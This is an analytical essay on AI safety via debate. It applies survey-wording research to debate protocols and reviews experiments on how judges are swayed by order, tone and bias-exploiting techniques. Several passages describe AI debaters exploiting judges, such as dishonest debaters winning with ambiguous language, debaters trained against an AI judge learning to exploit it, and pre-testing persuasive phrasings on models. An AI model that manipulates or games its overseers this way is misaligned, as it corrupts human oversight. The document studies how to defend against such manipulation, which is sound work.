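Debaters control some of the changes to questions that survey researchers have tested, and the protocol's designers control others. Designers can fix their own choices in advance, but they can only limit or check what a debater writes.

| Edit | Who controls it | Survey evidence | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harsher or milder word for the same thing | Debater | Up to 21 points for "forbid" and "allow", and hard to predict | The opponent restates the claim, or some judges read a plain paraphrase |
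| A term that changes the subject | Debater | 39 points for "welfare" | Define the terms before the debate starts |
| Asserting a claim for the judge to accept | Debater | 5 to 15 points from acquiescence | Show the opposing claim beside it |
| Adding a reason for one side | Debater | 0 to about 17 points | Give the opponent equal space to reply |
| Order of a debater's own points | Debater | Readers favor early items in a long list | List the disputed points in random order before the verdict |
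| Raising a related question first | Debater | 0 to 36 points | Give each sub-question to a separate judge |
| Form of the verdict question | Protocol | Acquiescence, as with "Do you agree" | Name both answers |
| Order of the answers | Protocol | About 2 points for two options read aloud, more on long printed lists | Rotate |
| Order of the speakers | Protocol | No close equivalent | Simultaneous turns, shown in both orders |
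| Allowing "cannot tell" | Protocol | 20 to 25 points more choose "no opinion" | Offer it, and ask how confident the judge is |

Of these wording changes, debate is best designed to handle added reasons. A survey respondent who hears only about job losses has to think of cheaper goods herself, but in a debate, the opponent gains by mentioning whatever the other side left out. This fails if the opponent doesn't know the missing reason, or if the debate ends before it comes up, which can happen because a debate follows only one line of argument.

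Tone is harder for an opponent to challenge. The opponent can point out that a word is loaded, but this uses up some of their limited space, and the judge may see it as a quibble. Restating the claim neutrally takes less space. If the two debaters can't agree on a neutral restatement, the word has probably changed what is being claimed as well as the tone, and they need to settle which claim they are disputing.

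Debate breaks a question into sub-questions. Irving and colleagues describe a debate over how many prime numbers there are below some limit. Alice gives a total for the whole range and for half of it, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this until they are arguing about a single number that the judge can check. That last question is so simple that its wording can hardly affect the judge's answer. A debate about people or policy may never reach such a simple question, and the judge may answer one sub-question with the previous one still in mind, as survey respondents did with the questions about the two kinds of reporters. Using a new judge for each sub-question would prevent this but would cost more.

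The verdict question should be the easiest part to get right, though its wording varies between protocols. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an AI judge, instructed to ignore persuasive language, decides whether Alice's original answer is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't. A human judge might lean toward yes, which would favor Alice in every debate. If both debaters have given an answer, asking "Which answer is correct, Alice's or Bob's?" avoids this. If Bob has only objections, the designers could ask half of the judges whether Alice's answer is correct and the other half whether it contains an error, then compare the verdicts.

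A "cannot tell" option, like a no-opinion filter in a survey, can let a judge avoid the effort of deciding. If designers record the judge's confidence instead, they keep every verdict and can set the weak ones aside later. Two debate experiments from 2026 give contradictory evidence on whether confidence identifies weak verdicts.

### What experiments with human judges have measured

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in late 2019 on how evaluators could get correct answers from experts in subjects the evaluators don't know. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's human studies showed that dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language. This is a wording effect, though no split ballot has measured it. The institute now asks researchers to test debate protocols with human participants.

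Later experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer that is right half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the early results. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that optimizing the debaters for persuasiveness improved the results. In both studies, the debaters wrote each round's arguments at the same time, and the researchers swapped the order in which the judge saw them. Like rotation in a poll, swapping evens out an order effect, but researchers also need to compare verdicts under the two orders to learn how large the effect is.

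Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges with strong views about COVID-19, half mainstream and half skeptical. The judges decided whether claims were true or false before and after either a debate or a consultancy session with a single adviser. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over 448 debates, and went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent over 448 consultancy sessions. In each round, debater A wrote first, then debater B, then the judge. Comparing debate with consultancy can't isolate the effect of that order or of how the claims were worded. True-or-false questions are also the format most exposed to acquiescence, and averaging accuracy over true and false claims would hide a tendency to answer "true".

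Carro and colleagues ran five experiments in 2026 with 507 people. The claims concerned ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know about, and about half of the participants started with a false general belief about their subject. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Accuracy among judges of ordinary debates rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a statistically significant increase, while accuracy with a single adviser hardly changed, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The debate percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which would give the final figure a standard error of about 5 points, so it is not clearly better than a coin toss.

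The researchers showed the arguments in both orders, but they don't compare the two in their main results for human judges, and they didn't vary the wording of a claim. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had measured the effect of speaking order, but with an AI judge. When debaters spoke in turn, the judge significantly favored the second, who could answer the first without facing a reply.

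### An experiment that changed how one side argued

The closest study to a split ballot on debate is *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026). They wrote debates about four detective stories, in which one AI system accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. For each story they produced an ordinary debate and 16 altered ones. In each altered debate, one side's later turns used a technique meant to exploit a bias in judgment. The techniques were technical-sounding language, greater length, faulty reasoning, and repeated appeals to the facts in the opening. The evidence in the story stayed the same. Each of the 369 judges in the analysis read one debate, chose a side, and earned a bonus if they were right.

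When the first speaker used a technique, 66.9 percent of judges chose that speaker, compared with 49.7 percent when the second speaker used one. Liu and colleagues report half of this 17.2-point difference, 8.6 points, as the average gain to the side with the technique (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimated gain for each technique was between 7 and 11 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

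The average gain came from the second speaker. In the ordinary debates, 70.8 percent of the 72 judges chose the first speaker. Compared with that figure, the techniques gained the first speaker nothing and the second about 21 percentage points. The analysis assumed equal gains, and the data differ from that assumption by about two standard errors. The imbalance could be chance, or the techniques may mainly help the side that is behind.

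Of the changes tested, only the technical language closely resembles rewording a survey question. The longer arguments added a supporting reason, and the faulty reasoning changed the argument itself. Technical language had an estimated gain of 7.2 points, with an interval from −3.9 to 17.8. The study is therefore stronger evidence that presentation matters in debate than that individual words do.

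Liu and colleagues also had six AI models judge each altered version, and kept it only if at least one model moved toward the altered side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new one. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from techniques that had already worked on a model, so it is a poor guide to what an ordinary debater's style does. It is a better guide to what a debater could do by testing its arguments on models first. Without a group of unselected versions, we can't tell how much the selection added.

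The opponent in these debates also had no chance to respond to the altered style, because the researchers regenerated only the altered side's turns. The opponent's rebuttal therefore addressed only the content of the argument. In a real debate, an opponent could call the reasoning faulty or translate the jargon. The main question the experiment leaves open is whether that would remove the 8.6 points.

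Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side, which accused the real culprit, spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues read this as an effect of speaking order. But each story ran in only one order, with the truthful side first in two stories and second in the other two. If the two stories in which it spoke first were easier to solve, that could produce the same gap without any order effect. The six AI models did slightly better on the ordinary debates when the truthful side spoke second, which doesn't suggest that those two stories were easier for them. Four stories are too few to settle the question without running each one in both orders.

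The judges were bad at noticing the techniques. They reported biased argument in 55 percent of the altered debates and in 49 percent of the ordinary ones. The 88 who correctly named the altered side voted for it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the rest. Noticing a technique may therefore protect people from it. However, the judges answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, and a person who has just voted against a side may be more likely to call it biased.

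Confident judges weren't reliable either, since those who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. By contrast, when Carro and colleagues (2026) kept only judgments with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3 to 74.0 percent. One possible reason is that their debaters could give judges facts about a real subject, making the judges both more confident and more accurate, while confidence about a detective story may come from a hunch. So discarding unsure verdicts could raise accuracy on some questions and lower it on others.

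### Whether the survey results carry over

Wording and order effects are probably smaller in debates than in surveys. Survey respondents take seconds to answer questions that are usually about opinions, and nobody challenges the question. Rahman and colleagues' judges spent about 11 minutes on a task. A judge also ends a debate with more relevant facts in mind than she started with, and having such facts in mind seems to make survey answers more stable.

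A question with a right answer also gives evidence something to work on. Suppose that wording acts on a judge in the way the analysis by Liu and colleagues assumes, as a fixed push on the log-odds of her verdict. Their estimate of the push is 0.366. If the evidence alone would lead p of the judges to the right answer, the share after a push toward the wrong one is

1 / (1 + e^(0.366 − L)), where L = ln[p / (1 − p)]

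If 50 percent of judges would otherwise have been right, 41 percent are. Likewise, 90 percent falls to 86 percent, and 99 percent falls to 98.6 percent. The same susceptibility changes fewer verdicts when the evidence is clear, so it is very important for a debate to end on a point that judges can easily check.

On the other hand, acquiescence and answer-order effects may matter in debate because debate is meant to let people judge questions they can't answer themselves. In surveys, these effects tend to be larger on such questions. A judge who can't follow the argument has to rely on something else, which could be how a claim sounds.

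Not all judges read at length. Carro and colleagues' 2026 debates contained at most 600 words. Liu and colleagues required judges to spend at least 61 to 83 seconds on a debate, depending on its length. Those judges saw an opponent's case, and their question had a right answer that earned them a small reward, but they still moved by about 9 points. This weakens the idea that a right answer and an opposing side are enough to make presentation irrelevant, though it doesn't show that words like "forbid" or "welfare" would move a judge.

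Survey researchers also mostly weren't trying to shift people's answers, whereas a trained debater tries to shift the judge's answer in every debate. According to Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters against a weaker AI judge on mathematical reasoning. Accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. It is unknown whether training against people would have the same result, because the techniques that Liu and colleagues tested came from the researchers' instructions rather than from training.

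### When both debaters choose their words

If both debaters word their claims to win, the effects of their wording may cancel out. Khan and colleagues' result favors this view. Making the debaters more persuasive helped judges find the truth, which should not have happened if persuasive skill worked mainly through presentation. A single adviser has no opponent to offset the effects of wording. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of human oversight, cites a 2024 experiment with AI judges and advisers in which stronger advisers won more agreement and made judges less accurate.

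How completely the pushes cancel depends on how evenly matched the debaters are. Suppose each side writes 100 versions of its case and knows exactly how each would affect the judges, and the effects of the versions have a standard deviation of 3 points. Each side then gains about 7.5 points from its best version. On average the gains cancel, but one best version will usually be slightly better than the other. The remaining difference has a standard deviation of

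√2 × 0.43 × 3 ≈ 1.8 points

where 0.43 is the standard deviation of the highest of 100 random draws from a standard bell curve. An equal contest therefore turns a possible advantage of 7.5 points into an error of about 2 points that is as likely to favor the truth as not.

An honest debater may have fewer versions to choose from, because some of the most persuasive phrasings will overstate the case. If only 10 of her 100 versions are accurate, the best of those gains her about 4.6 points, while a dishonest opponent choosing from all 100 of his still gains 7.5. That gives him an advantage of about 3 points unless someone catches the overstatement. In a debate, the honest debater is supposed to point it out, and the judge has to see why it matters.

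No experiment described here directly tested whether opposing presentations cancel. Liu and colleagues altered one side at a time, so they measured how much a technique helps against an opponent who doesn't use one. A better test would have four groups of judges, in which neither side, only the honest side, only the dishonest side, or both sides used the technique. It would also let each debater read and answer the other's actual words. If judges were as accurate when both sides used the technique as when neither did, that would be evidence that the presentations cancel.

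### Why more judges don't remove a shared shift

When judges make independent errors, a majority vote is more accurate than one judge, provided that each is right more often than not. If each judge is right with probability p, the chance that most of n judges are right is approximately the area of a standard bell curve below

z = (p − 0.5)√n / √(p(1 − p))

About 52 percent of the judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment were right. The table gives the chance of a correct majority if 52 percent of judges favor the right answer, and the chance if the other side's wording lowers that share by 5 points, to 47 percent.

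| Number of judges | 52 percent favor the right answer | Wording lowers this to 47 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 47 |
| 11 | 55 | 42 |
| 101 | 66 | 27 |
| 1,001 | 90 | 3 |

The wording lowers accuracy by 5 points with one judge and by 87 points with 1,001, because a large panel very reliably picks the side that judges slightly favor, and the wording has changed which side that is. Adding judges cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not the error caused by the wording, since every judge reads the same words.

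The judges in Carro and colleagues' 2026 study did better in panels. After a debate, simple voting raised the accuracy of small groups from 43.1 to 62.5 percent, and voting weighted by confidence raised it from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussion after the debate added no further improvement. Increasing panels of AI judges from three members to seven did not reliably improve accuracy. When the researchers gave most members of a panel the same false belief, voting preserved the error. Voudouris and colleagues (2026) had predicted this and argued that more diverse juries might help. Diverse backgrounds can help with wording effects only if some judges respond to the wording differently. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, judges who had debating experience or were familiar with the technique were no less likely to follow it.

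Varying what the judges read works better for some edits than for others. Designers can balance out speaker order by rotating it, which is simplest when the debaters write at the same time. When debaters speak in turn, the second speaker responds to the first, so the designers have to rerun the whole debate with the roles exchanged.

Wording effects don't cancel out in this way when judges read different paraphrases. Suppose half the judges read the debater's own wording, which lowers support for the right answer by 5 points, and the other half read a neutral paraphrase, which has no effect. Then 49.5 percent favor the right answer, and a panel of 101 is correct about 46 percent of the time. If every judge reads the neutral version, the panel's accuracy returns to 66 percent, so the only reason to split the judges is to detect the shift. But, as with the Scottish question, detecting a 5-point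 shift takes about 1,600 people per version, too many for one debate. Designers could instead spread those judges over hundreds of debates by the same AI system and measure how much it gains on average from its own wording. That average could miss a phrase that works only in a few important debates.

A panel can also decline to decide close cases, for example by issuing a verdict only if more than 60 percent of judges agree. In the case where wording has moved 5 points and 53 percent favor the wrong answer, a panel of 101 would endorse that answer about 8 percent of the time, and a panel of 1,001 almost never would. If the evidence is clear enough to convince 75 percent of judges, the same wording effect lowers that to 70 percent, and a panel of 101 still reaches the right verdict about 99 percent of the time. But many debates on hard questions would end without a verdict. The rule also has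 to allow for the largest shift a debater can find, and a margin wide enough for a shift like the one from "welfare" to "assistance to the poor" would leave almost every debate undecided.
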